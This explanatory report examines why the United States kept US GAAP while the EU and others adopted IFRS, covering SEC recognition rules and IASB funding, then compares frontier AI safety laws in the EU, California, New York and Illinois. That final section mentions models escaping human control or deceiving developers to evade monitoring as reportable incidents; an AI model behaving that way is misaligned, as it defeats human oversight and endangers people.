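Large economies may refuse a global standard because they value control, even if adopting it would benefit them economically. In an earlier study, Ramanna and Sletten found that more powerful countries were less likely to adopt IFRS. The researchers took this as a sign that such countries were less willing to give up authority. This explanation is hard to separate from the network one, since powerful countries usually have large home markets too.

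The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that governments with large internal markets determine whether global regulation works. Other governments adapt to their rules to keep access to their customers and investors, while the large economies lose relatively little by keeping their own rules. A common standard takes hold when the large economies agree, but rival standards can survive when they don't.

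Accounting only partly fits this theory. Dozens of countries followed the EU. But American and European leaders both said for years that they wanted a single standard, and much of the resistance came from companies, investors and officials within the United States. A theory about bargaining between governments explains little about why the SEC failed to carry out a policy it had endorsed.

Elliot Posner's *Making Rules for Global Finance* (2009) argues that the EU gained influence over American regulators once it had built stronger central authority over its own financial markets. This helps explain why the SEC stopped requiring reconciliation in 2007. By then the EU could speak for thousands of companies using one set of standards, which no single European country could have done. But that influence didn't extend to the rules for American companies.

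In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that countries do well in private international rule-making when their domestic institutions fit the international body. FASB gave the United States one experienced organization that could collect American views and present them in London, while most European countries had weaker or more divided systems. The theory explains American influence over IFRS better than it explains the American decision not to use them. FASB helped the United States shape the global standard, but it also gave the country a good alternative to it.

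### How other economies chose

In *Why do countries adopt IFRS?*, Ramanna reports that Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States still required their own standards in 2007. All except the United States have since changed the rules for their own listed companies.

| Jurisdiction | Rules for domestic listed companies' group accounts | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | IFRS as endorsed by the EU | 2005 |
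| China | Chinese standards modeled on IFRS | 2007 |
| Brazil | IFRS | 2010 |
| Japan | Japanese standards, with IFRS as an option | 2010 for the option |
| Canada | IFRS, or US GAAP for companies registered with the SEC | 2011 |
| South Korea | IFRS | 2011 |
| India | Indian standards modeled on IFRS | 2016 |
| United States | US GAAP | Before IFRS existed |

Canadian regulators chose IFRS, although a simple network model would have predicted US GAAP. More than 80% of Canada's exports went to the United States, which also supplied over 60% of foreign investment in Canadian shares. Many Canadian companies, especially in oil and gas, wanted US GAAP. Ramanna's *The International Politics of IFRS Harmonization* suggests two likely reasons for the decision: Canadians were comfortable with a standard-setting board that had British roots, and they wanted to distinguish themselves from the United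 States.

Canada gave up less by adopting IFRS than you would expect from its trade with the United States. Canadian companies registered with the SEC could keep using US GAAP, so those with the closest ties to American investors could still share a standard with American companies. Even so, Canada's decision shows that trade alone does not determine which standard a country adopts.

China changed its accounting standards to resemble IFRS but kept exceptions. One concerned related parties, meaning people or companies with close ties to the business. A state-owned steelmaker might buy coal from a state-owned mine, ship it on a state-owned railway and borrow from a state-owned bank. A strict reading of IFRS could have required it to disclose details of all these dealings, because the same government controlled every company. China's finance ministry argued that this was too burdensome, and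 the IASB changed its standard to require less disclosure from state-owned companies. That was a large concession, because investors use such disclosures to see whether a company's profits come from favorable deals with its owner.

China also had a trade reason to move closer to IFRS. Foreign competitors often accused its manufacturers of selling goods abroad below cost. Accounts that foreign courts and officials trusted could help a company show its true costs. China could pursue this benefit without accepting every international rule.

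India had less success getting its concerns heard. Tata Steel, a large Indian company, had borrowed in euros to pay for its European operations. If the euro rose, the debt grew in rupees, but the European business earned euros to repay it. IFRS still required the company to convert the debt into rupees in its group accounts. The resulting swings amounted to about 64% of its net income in 2009 and could have affected the conditions on its loans. Ramanna thinks problems like this help explain why India postponed its convergence project twice in the two years to 2011.

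Ramanna used these field studies to develop a way to predict how countries would respond to IFRS. A country that was culturally close to the powers behind the IASB but had little influence was likely to adopt IFRS, as Canada did. A more distant country with a lot of influence would probably negotiate exceptions, as China did. A distant country with little influence would either delay, as India did, or look for regional allies.

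The framework works less well outside the countries that inspired it. Ramanna expected Japan to seek exceptions, but Japan mainly responded by letting companies choose IFRS. South Korea and Brazil both adopted IFRS, though one might have expected them to hesitate because they had less influence than China and no special closeness to the British and European founders. Ramanna warned that international politics was only part of the explanation.

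Japan's choice makes more sense if the model applies to each company separately. A carmaker with factories and shareholders on several continents may save money by using IFRS, while for a regional railway with local investors, IFRS may only add costs. Optional use lets the carmaker switch without forcing the railway to follow. But investors may find the two companies harder to compare, which was one reason the SEC dropped its plan for early use. FASB also opposed giving American companies a choice before the SEC had decided to move all of them to IFRS. Leuz was not very convinced by the comparability argument against a free choice, because common standards alone don't make companies report in the same way.

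### Why did the EU join while the United States stayed out?

The EU's economy was roughly as large as that of the United States, so size alone cannot explain why only the EU adopted IFRS. European law had supposedly harmonized accounting since 1978, but it gave member states so many options that investors still struggled to compare a French company with a German one. IFRS therefore helped make European companies comparable with each other as well as with the rest of the world, whereas American companies had already shared a rulebook for decades.

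European governments also had a stronger reason to look for new rules. Many national systems served banks, tax offices and creditors more than outside shareholders, and large companies increasingly wanted to raise money from international investors. US GAAP would have met that need, but adopting it wholesale was politically impossible, and IFRS were the only international alternative.

The EU made the switch to IFRS easier by requiring it only for the consolidated accounts of listed groups, which combine the parent company with its subsidiaries. Member states could keep national rules for individual companies' accounts, which many states used to calculate taxes and limit dividends. A German group could publish IFRS accounts for investors while its parent company still used German rules for its own. In most member states, companies that can choose still prefer the national standards, according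 to Gelter. The United States would have found it harder to separate investor reporting from tax accounting because of the tax rule on LIFO.

The EU's size affected the terms on which it adopted IFRS. As the IASB's most important user, it could refuse parts of a standard with little risk that the board would stop working with it. It used this power in the IAS 39 carve-out, and Bushman and Landsman noted that it later postponed accepting that standard's replacement, IFRS 9. A small country could also have written exceptions, but foreign investors might have stopped treating its accounts as IFRS. The United States could have expected the same freedom as the EU, because the IASB badly wanted the world's largest capital market to join.

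The EU and the United States were both large enough to choose whether to adopt IFRS, but their existing rules made adoption much more attractive to the EU. The EU was replacing national systems that did not work well together. The United States would have had to give up a single system that most of its investors and companies found adequate, for a modest improvement in comparability.

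## How do the two systems coexist, and what does it cost?

The United States kept US GAAP for its own companies, but since 2007 it has let foreign companies listed there report under IFRS without reconciling their results to US GAAP. The European Union likewise accepts US GAAP from American companies. A French drugmaker can therefore list in New York, and an American one in Paris, without changing its accounting.

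### What the SEC changed in 2007

Before the change, foreign companies listed in the United States could file accounts under IFRS or their home country's rules, but they had to add a reconciliation to US GAAP. Suppose a European carmaker's accounts differed from US GAAP only in the cost of developing new engines, part of which IFRS treats as an asset. Ignoring tax, its reconciliation might have looked like this:

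| Invented figures | € million |
|---|---|
| Profit under IFRS | 500 |
| Subtract this year's development costs that IFRS treats as an asset | −120 |
| Add back this year's charge for earlier development costs, which US GAAP had already deducted | +70 |
| Profit under US GAAP | 450 |

A real company might have had a dozen such differences to track every year.

For financial years ending after November 15, 2007, the SEC no longer requires foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP if they meet the conditions in its *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008). A company must state "explicitly and unreservedly" that it complies with IFRS as issued by the IASB, and its auditor must confirm this without qualification. Companies that use a national version of IFRS, or any other foreign rules, still have to reconcile.

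Many supporters of the change wanted the SEC to accept national versions of IFRS too. The SEC accepted only the IASB's version, so that investors would have to learn just one. This affected some European companies, because the EU had left out part of the standard on financial instruments. The vast majority published accounts that complied with the IASB's version anyway, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements*. For two more years, listed companies that had already used the EU's exception could reconcile to the IASB's version instead of US GAAP (Mondaq's *Countdown to the Elimination of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements*).

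These conditions gave companies a reason to avoid local exceptions and governments a reason not to create them. The United States helped keep IFRS uniform without using the standards at home.

Only foreign private issuers benefit. A company organized abroad normally qualifies, but it loses the status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and at least one of the following is also true:

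- most of its executives or directors are US citizens or residents;
- more than half of its assets are in the United States;
- it runs its business mainly from the United States.

An Irish company with 60% American shareholders qualifies as a foreign private issuer if its managers, assets and headquarters are in Europe. If it moves its headquarters to Boston, it loses that status and has to report under US GAAP like an American company.

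### Why the SEC thought it could accept IFRS

The SEC received about 125 letters on its proposal, and professional users of accounts disagreed about whether the reconciliation was useful. Some investors and analysts said it showed large differences in profit, including items they would not otherwise have known about. Opponents of the change also thought that preparing it helped auditors catch mistakes in how companies applied IFRS. Others found it too technical to be helpful, and the foreign companies Novartis and Nokia reported that analysts rarely asked about theirs.

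A reconciliation also couldn't make two companies fully comparable. Both rulebooks allow companies some choices, and old transactions can affect accounts for decades. If a company bought a rival before the boards aligned their takeover rules, its IFRS and US GAAP figures for that purchase could still differ. The SEC therefore expected some differences to remain however far convergence went.

For the same reason, it did not wait for the boards to reach a particular degree of convergence. It thought a sound process for bringing the standards together was more important, and it expected that process to continue because investors would keep demanding comparable accounts. It believed the two systems could "co-exist in the U.S. public capital markets" in the meantime.

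Fewer than 200 companies and organizations funded the IASB when its trustees agreed on a new approach to funding in 2006. The trustees wanted a wider range of contributors, enough pressure to make it hard to benefit without paying, and no conditions that could compromise the board's independence. Each major economy would pay a share based on its GDP.

The SEC found the IASB trustees' progress on funding encouraging. Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already moved from voluntary payments to a levy or a national contribution. The SEC argued that supporting this effort would do more good than keeping the reconciliation requirement. It was also working with the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and an international association of securities regulators to create a body to make the trustees more accountable to public authorities.

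The SEC was relying on the boards to keep converging and on the IASB to find stable funding, but companies could use the new rule immediately, whether or not either happened.

### The EU accepts US GAAP

EU law created the reverse problem for American companies. Foreign companies that sold securities on the EU's regulated markets had to use IFRS or rules that the European Commission considered equivalent. Rules could be equivalent without matching IFRS, as long as investors could assess a company similarly under them and so would probably make the same decisions about buying, keeping or selling its securities.

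In December 2008 the Commission decided that US GAAP and Japanese standards met this test from the start of 2009. It temporarily accepted the standards of Canada, China, India and South Korea while those countries moved towards IFRS. The SEC had published its roadmap for American companies a month earlier, and their switch to IFRS still looked possible, but the EU accepted US GAAP without requiring an American promise to adopt IFRS.

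EU equivalence applies to the accounts an American group publishes for investors. The group's European subsidiaries may still have to prepare their own accounts under local rules, so even with equivalence the group may need more than one set of accounts.

### Did recognition remove the pressure to merge?

Some opponents of the SEC's decision, including the CFA Institute, warned that it would hold back convergence. Many supporters expected it to encourage convergence by showing the boards that their progress brought results.

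Convergence continued after the SEC dropped reconciliation in 2007. The boards issued their common revenue standard more than six years later and did most of their joint work on leases in between. The SEC published its roadmap in 2008, when American officials came closest to planning a full switch. If complaints from foreign companies had been the main force behind the project, it should have weakened that year.

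The argument is stronger for the years after 2011, when the SEC kept putting off its decision. By then, foreign companies could use IFRS in New York and American companies could use US GAAP in Europe, so the delay threatened few companies' access to a market. If every European company in New York had still been paying for a reconciliation, they and their governments would probably have complained each time the SEC missed a date.

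Recognition also created a new grievance, because a foreign company listed in New York could now choose between IFRS and US GAAP while its American competitor could not. American accountants were still asking for the same choice in 2014, but granting it would have left both systems in place.

Recognition therefore made it easier for the SEC to do nothing, but it was probably not the main reason the United States did not adopt IFRS. LIFO users would have opposed the switch anyway, and small companies would still have paid to switch and gained little.

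### Did investors lose anything?

Kim, Li and Li (2012), in *Does eliminating the Form 20-F reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP have capital market consequences?*, looked for signs that investors knew less about foreign companies after 2007. When traders fear that others are better informed, they demand a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which makes shares more expensive to trade. The researchers found no evidence of this, and no significant effect on the companies' cost of equity, analysts' forecasts or institutional ownership. Companies also did not start publishing reconciliations voluntarily, as they might have if investors had missed them.

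These results support the claim some companies made to the SEC that hardly anyone read their reconciliations. But the change coincided with the financial crisis, when share prices and trading costs swung so much that a small loss of information would have been hard to detect. The study also predates the separate standards on leases and credit losses, so it can't show what a reconciliation would reveal today.

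How much investors miss depends on the type of difference. IFRS accounts include notes on development costs, so an analyst could roughly reproduce the carmaker's conversion above. A bank's allowance for bad loans is much harder to convert, because an outsider generally lacks the data to estimate the extra losses that US GAAP requires banks to record on sound loans.

In *Are IFRS-based and US GAAP-based accounting amounts comparable?*, Barth, Landsman, Lang and colleagues (2012) matched companies that had switched to IFRS, drawn from 27 countries, with similar American companies. They tested whether accounting figures were related to outcomes such as share prices in the same way in both groups. For example, if an extra dollar of profit per share goes with a share price about $12 higher in one group and $7 higher in the other, investors can't interpret a dollar of profit the same way in both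 groups.

The foreign companies' figures were more comparable with American ones under IFRS than under national rules, though significant differences remained. The improvement was greater for companies that had to switch than for those that chose to, in countries with strong enforcement or common-law systems, and in more recent years.

American investors could therefore compare companies more easily after other countries adopted IFRS, even though American companies changed nothing. The study can't fully separate the effect of IFRS from other changes in the same period, such as the boards' own convergence work and closer links between stock markets. Still, it suggests that investors were better off with two systems than with the old patchwork of national rules.

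### Who pays for two systems?

Foreign companies listed in New York no longer have to convert their results to US GAAP if they use the IASB's version of IFRS, so their burden is light.

American multinationals pay more, mostly for accounting within the group. A manufacturer with a subsidiary in Australia needs local accounts that follow IFRS and a second set of figures for its US GAAP accounts at home. A common standard would remove much of that work. It would save less in Germany, where many subsidiaries use national rules for their own accounts and would need a second set of figures even if the parent switched to IFRS. Companies that buy foreign businesses also pay to convert the accounts of each one.

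Investors who buy shares around the world have to learn both rulebooks and adjust for the differences, or accept less precise comparisons. One investor group warned the SEC in 2007 that the extra work could make investment decisions more costly. The SEC replied that the change affected few companies relative to the size of the American market, and that learning IFRS would be worthwhile as more companies used them. That has proved true for investors with money in many countries, but someone who owns shares in a single foreign company benefits much less from the same effort.

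Having two systems costs most domestic companies almost nothing. A regional American retailer with no foreign subsidiaries and few foreign investors can ignore IFRS. If the United States had adopted IFRS, however, the retailer would have had to retrain its staff and check its loan agreements. The arrangement has lasted partly because its costs fall mainly on large companies and professional investors, who can usually afford them, while merging the systems would have imposed costs on thousands of companies that now bear almost none.

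The accounting researcher David Koo suggests that two systems may be better than one. George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* summarizes his paper with John Jiang and Isabel Wang, which draws on company data, earlier research and comparisons by audit firms. The share of companies outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022, although some experts had feared after the SEC's 2012 report that other countries would turn away from IFRS.

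Using comparisons published by KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, Koo and his colleagues also found that differences between the two rulebooks had peaked before 2012. The more recent drift is compatible with this finding, since the gap can widen again and still be smaller than it was at its peak. But these comparisons mainly describe differences in the rules, and a single disagreement over bank loans can change reported profit more than many small differences in disclosure. A shorter list of differences therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accounts have become more alike.

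Koo calls the arrangement "managed divergence". Each board keeps its own process but consults the other and learns from it. He argues that because the two sets of standards are roughly equal in quality, better information might not justify the cost of switching. He also thinks a single worldwide standard would cause more conflict over who controls it.

The growth of IFRS is good evidence that the global standard could thrive without the United States. It is weaker evidence that two standards are better than one, because no one can observe how a single standard would have performed. Koo's argument also depends on the two sides continuing to cooperate, which became less certain in 2025.

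### The SEC questions its own decision

In June 2025 the SEC (2025) asked the public whether it should change the definition of a foreign private issuer. The companies benefiting from that status were no longer the ones the SEC had in mind when it wrote the rules. In 2003, foreign companies filing annual reports were most often incorporated or based in Canada and the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*. By 2023 they were most often incorporated in the Cayman Islands and most often headquartered in mainland China.

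Most foreign private issuers' shares also traded almost entirely in the United States. The SEC had excused these companies from some American rules because it assumed that a regulator at home was supervising them and that their main market was abroad. A company based in China, incorporated in the Cayman Islands and traded only in New York might fit neither assumption.

The SEC asked about several possible changes, including:

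- lowering the 50% limit on American shareholders;
- requiring a minimum amount of trading outside the United States;
- requiring a listing on a major foreign exchange;
- limiting the status to companies from countries whose regulation the SEC considers robust.

Comments were due by September 8. Two days later, SEC chairman Paul Atkins brought accounting into the dispute. In a speech in Paris, he warned that the SEC might review the 2007 decision, which he had voted for as a commissioner. He treated "full, stable funding" for the IASB as one of the decision's premises.

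Atkins complained about the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021 to write rules for reporting on matters such as climate risk. The foundation now had to find money for two boards. Atkins wanted the foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues" and warned against using accounting standards to pursue political or social goals, according to Ho's *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*.

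The speech therefore combined a concern about funding with an objection to sustainability reporting. Atkins also criticized two EU laws that impose sustainability duties on some American companies, as the law firm Linklaters noted. IPE, a European pensions magazine, linked the remarks to wider scrutiny of environmental and social rules. The SEC had discussed the IASB's funding at length in 2007, so the concern about funding wasn't just a pretext.

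Atkins said that the review of the foreign private issuer definition was "not a signal" that the SEC wanted to discourage foreign listings, but its effects could still be severe for some companies. A company that loses this status has to prepare full US GAAP accounts and follow other domestic rules, such as quarterly reporting. If the SEC restored the reconciliation requirement instead, the company could keep its IFRS accounts but would have to add a conversion to US GAAP.

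The two measures would also affect different companies. A minimum foreign trading requirement would exclude the Cayman company but not a British bank with an active listing in London. Restoring reconciliation would affect the bank and every other foreign private issuer that uses IFRS.

Some Americans wanted the reconciliation requirement restored regardless of what happened to the IASB's funding. Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB from 1987 to 1997, told Ho that convergence "no longer seems to be an imperative" and that the SEC should seriously consider restoring the requirement. Jack Ciesielski, whose research firm had objected in 2007 to dropping it, argued that reconciliations had provided first-rate evidence of how far results under the two systems differed. Without them, the boards could compare their standards but had less information about the effect on actual companies. On this view,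 bringing reconciliation back would help the boards find and reduce the most important differences, though foreign companies would have to pay for it.

### Is the IASB's funding stable?

The IFRS Foundation replied that its two boards had separate funding and that neither board's standards required companies to use the other's. The foundation was also halfway through a two-year program to cut costs and find a lasting source of income.

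The IFRS Foundation was in no immediate danger of running out of money. Its revenue in 2024 was £67.6 million, of which 61%, or about £41 million, came from contributions and the rest from earnings such as licensing fees. The foundation reported that in 2025 it had a surplus of £1.3 million and increased its reserves to £49 million, equal to almost nine months of its 2024 revenue. It had a surplus partly because some contributions for 2024 arrived late and because it put off technology projects and hiring.

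The IASB's longer-term financial position was weaker. After its trustees discussed feedback from the SEC in October 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) acknowledged that jurisdictions' contributions to the board had fallen in real terms. Prices had risen, and some jurisdictions had reduced or stopped their payments. Just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require IFRS were contributing to the IASB.

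That falls well short of the plan the SEC had found encouraging in 2007, in which each major economy would pay its share and free riding would be very difficult. Atkins had reason to say that the premise had weakened, but the United States was itself paying far less than its share in 2012, when SEC staff criticized the foundation's funding. Neither the 2007 decision nor the reported passages of his speech specify how much money counts as "full" funding, so the SEC has considerable freedom to decide whether the foundation has met that standard.

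The IFRS Foundation cut its staff costs by 15% and decided to reduce each of its two boards gradually from 14 members to 10. In August 2026 it announced a five-year plan with separate budgets for the boards (IFRS Foundation, 2026). For the IASB, it will seek money from all the jurisdictions that use the standards and from investors and others in the capital markets who benefit from them, and it plans to earn more from licensing. Until that income arrives, the IASB may draw on its reserves.

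The plan for the ISSB looks more secure. The foundation has obtained commitments from philanthropies, governments and others that, with its existing income, should pay for that board's priorities through 2031. It will also open an office in Geneva in 2027 as the ISSB's seat. The accounting board was relying partly on savings while the sustainability board had several years of funding arranged, which is unlikely to reassure Atkins. But donors had committed these funds specifically to the ISSB, so the difference doesn't show that the foundation took money from accounting.

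The reorganization came with new leaders. Sam Woods will chair the IASB, and Steven Maijoor, a trustee since 2023, will chair the trustees. The monitoring board of public authorities approved Maijoor's appointment, according to the IFRS Foundation (2026). The SEC has a seat on that board, so it helps oversee the organization whose funding it is questioning. The foundation invited comments until November 16, 2026 on changes to its constitution that would put the smaller boards into effect, which the trustees expect to have 10 members each from 2028.

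### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The SEC was still considering its options in spring 2026. On March 10, Commissioner Mark Uyeda, speaking for himself and not the commission, said the SEC had received more than 80 letters on the definition of a foreign private issuer. He called IFRS filing without reconciliation "a major question being considered" and shared Atkins's concern about funding (Uyeda, 2026, *Remarks At The Institute Of International Bankers 2026 Annual Washington Conference*).

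The same speech contained evidence that the SEC was still willing to recognize some foreign rules. Congress had recently required directors and officers of foreign companies to report their trades in company shares to the SEC. Five days before Uyeda spoke, the agency exempted people already subject to similar rules at home. The exemptions covered Canada, the UK, all 27 EU countries, South Korea and several others, but not China or the Cayman Islands. If the SEC treated accounting the same way, it could keep accepting IFRS from companies based in countries whose regulators it trusts and demand more from companies based elsewhere. The 2025 consultation and these exemptions both point towards this selective approach, though the SEC has not said it will adopt it.

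In May the SEC proposed looser reporting rules for American companies but largely left out foreign private issuers until it had finished its review. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Foreign Private Issuers*, written after those proposals, reported that the SEC had still not formally proposed a new definition of the term. In July the SEC moved the project to the proposal stage of its agenda (Pinedo and Zepralka, 2026, *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda?*). The target for a proposal was October 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026), but Pinedo and Zepralka cautioned that the agency's dates were only guidelines.

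October passed, and by early December the SEC did not appear to have published a proposal. Foreign private issuers could still use IFRS without reconciling their accounts to US GAAP. A proposal wouldn't change that immediately, because the SEC would have to consider public comments and vote again before issuing a final rule.

If the SEC restored reconciliation, the European Commission could reconsider its acceptance of US GAAP, and American companies that sell securities in Europe might then face conversion costs of their own. This risk gives the SEC a reason to be careful. Restoring reconciliation would also bring back one of the pressures that first encouraged the two boards to converge.

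## How similar are frontier AI rules across jurisdictions?

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed binding safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act has covered these models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

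All four sets of rules require developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The rules differ much more on who checks the developers' work and whether anyone can stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What the four laws require

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this risk as including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Developers must notify the European Commission of such models, test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models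 secure.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by showing the Commission "alternative adequate means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code's chapter on safety, but Meta refused.

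California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and apply most of their duties only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the EU's Act and Code and on three state texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

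| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for large ones | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the regulator under the Code; public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 |
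| Usual deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Main powers | Demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them | Receive reports; sue for penalties | As in California, plus write further reporting rules | Receive reports and audits; sue for penalties |
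| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines for Illinois are those in an earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly.

A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe has to follow the EU's rules, but none of the three state laws applies to it. If it instead uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has revenue of $200 million, the states require it to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. It doesn't need a safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million. The main penalties in California and New York also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking these fines.

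Large developers face much higher maximum fines in the EU than in California. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in the EU, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The incident deadlines are easier to reconcile. Suppose a developer learns at noon on March 1, 2027 that its model escaped human control and caused a death in Europe. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on March 4 and to California by March 16. If it has signed the EU's Code, it must also report to the Commission's AI Office by March 11. One report written within 72 hours could meet all four deadlines. If people are still in imminent danger, all three states also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

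But the laws count different events as incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and nobody gets hurt, the state laws don't require a report of the theft alone. The EU's Code gives the developer five days to report a serious breach of this kind. The state laws do require a report, even without an injury, if a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

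### How the states came to share a text

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the original version of RAISE. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025).

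The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought this made New York's bill the better model for the country. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), it argued that New York's approach would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set minimum safety standards.

The following month, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced New York's "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework", California's term, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky models.

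Much of the final New York text matches California's word for word. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Both laws also list the same ten topics that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company.

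New York and California require nearly identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and California's law doesn't contain those words. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is a bigger difference, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites it in concluding that New York has created "another unique state standard".

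Illinois used the same definitions and ten topics, and it matched New York's 72-hour deadline, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Unlike California, Illinois will also require outside audits, starting in 2028. A California State Assembly committee had amended SB 53 to require them annually from 2030, which would have given the young industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law left them out.

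Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel for employees who want to report dangers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also wrongly lists this channel as a way Illinois goes beyond California. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

New York's and California's rules became more alike because New York dropped its main limit on what developers could release. Illinois kept the common text but added a new obligation, so states that copied from each other still ended up with different rules.

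### Similar documents, different limits

None of the three state laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. Suppose one developer promises in its framework never to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and another promises only to watch for misuse after releasing such a model. Both can comply if they cover the required topics, follow their own frameworks and don't mislead the public. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

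Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", regardless of what they have promised. Under the Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and hold back a model that fails to meet them. The EU therefore also leaves much of the judgment to developers, but the Commission can challenge it.

The laws also differ on who checks a developer's claims. California and New York let a large developer choose whether to hire outside assessors, but require it to describe its approach to using them and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model.

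In Illinois, the developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

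Readers can learn less about safety from an Illinois audit than they can about a company's accounts from a financial audit. A financial auditor checks the accounts against US GAAP or IFRS, which are the same for every company using them. An Illinois auditor will largely check each developer's conduct against the framework that developer wrote. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, while one that missed an ambitious target might fail.

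The EU's Code generally requires developers to have outside evaluators examine the model itself. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to test models itself or appoint experts to do it.

The rules differ most in whether a regulator can restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The state acts give no agency a comparable power. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Under these acts, a developer could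 still lawfully release a model that its own tests had found dangerous if its framework allowed it to.

Regulators also have different powers to change the requirements. New York's new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may require developers to report or publish more information. California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to change the law's main definitions, but it can only recommend changes. The European Commission can adjust the criteria for systemic risk. The EU has already amended other parts of the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, as the consolidated text underlying the Commission's *Article 53* shows.

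### Would any of them accept another's rules?

All three state laws contain a recognition clause, a little like the SEC's acceptance of IFRS from foreign companies. But these clauses apply only to federal rules.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document is then "deemed in compliance" with the state's incident-reporting section, but would still have to publish its framework.

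California would keep some control. A developer that broke the designated federal rule would also violate California's law, and the state's attorney general could sue a large developer for penalties. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. The federal rule doesn't have to provide for reports to California, so the state might have to learn about incidents from federal officials.

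New York's clause is almost the same, but it closes that gap by requiring developers that follow a federal rule to send New York copies of their incident reports when they file the reports with federal authorities.

Illinois could recognize federal rules more broadly than California and New York, but its conditions are stricter. Under its "Interoperability" section, a developer that follows a designated federal rule is "deemed in compliance with this Act", so recognition could also cover the framework and the annual audit. The federal rule must address catastrophic risks in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The Illinois agency "shall" designate rules that meet these conditions, whereas California and New York "may" do so.

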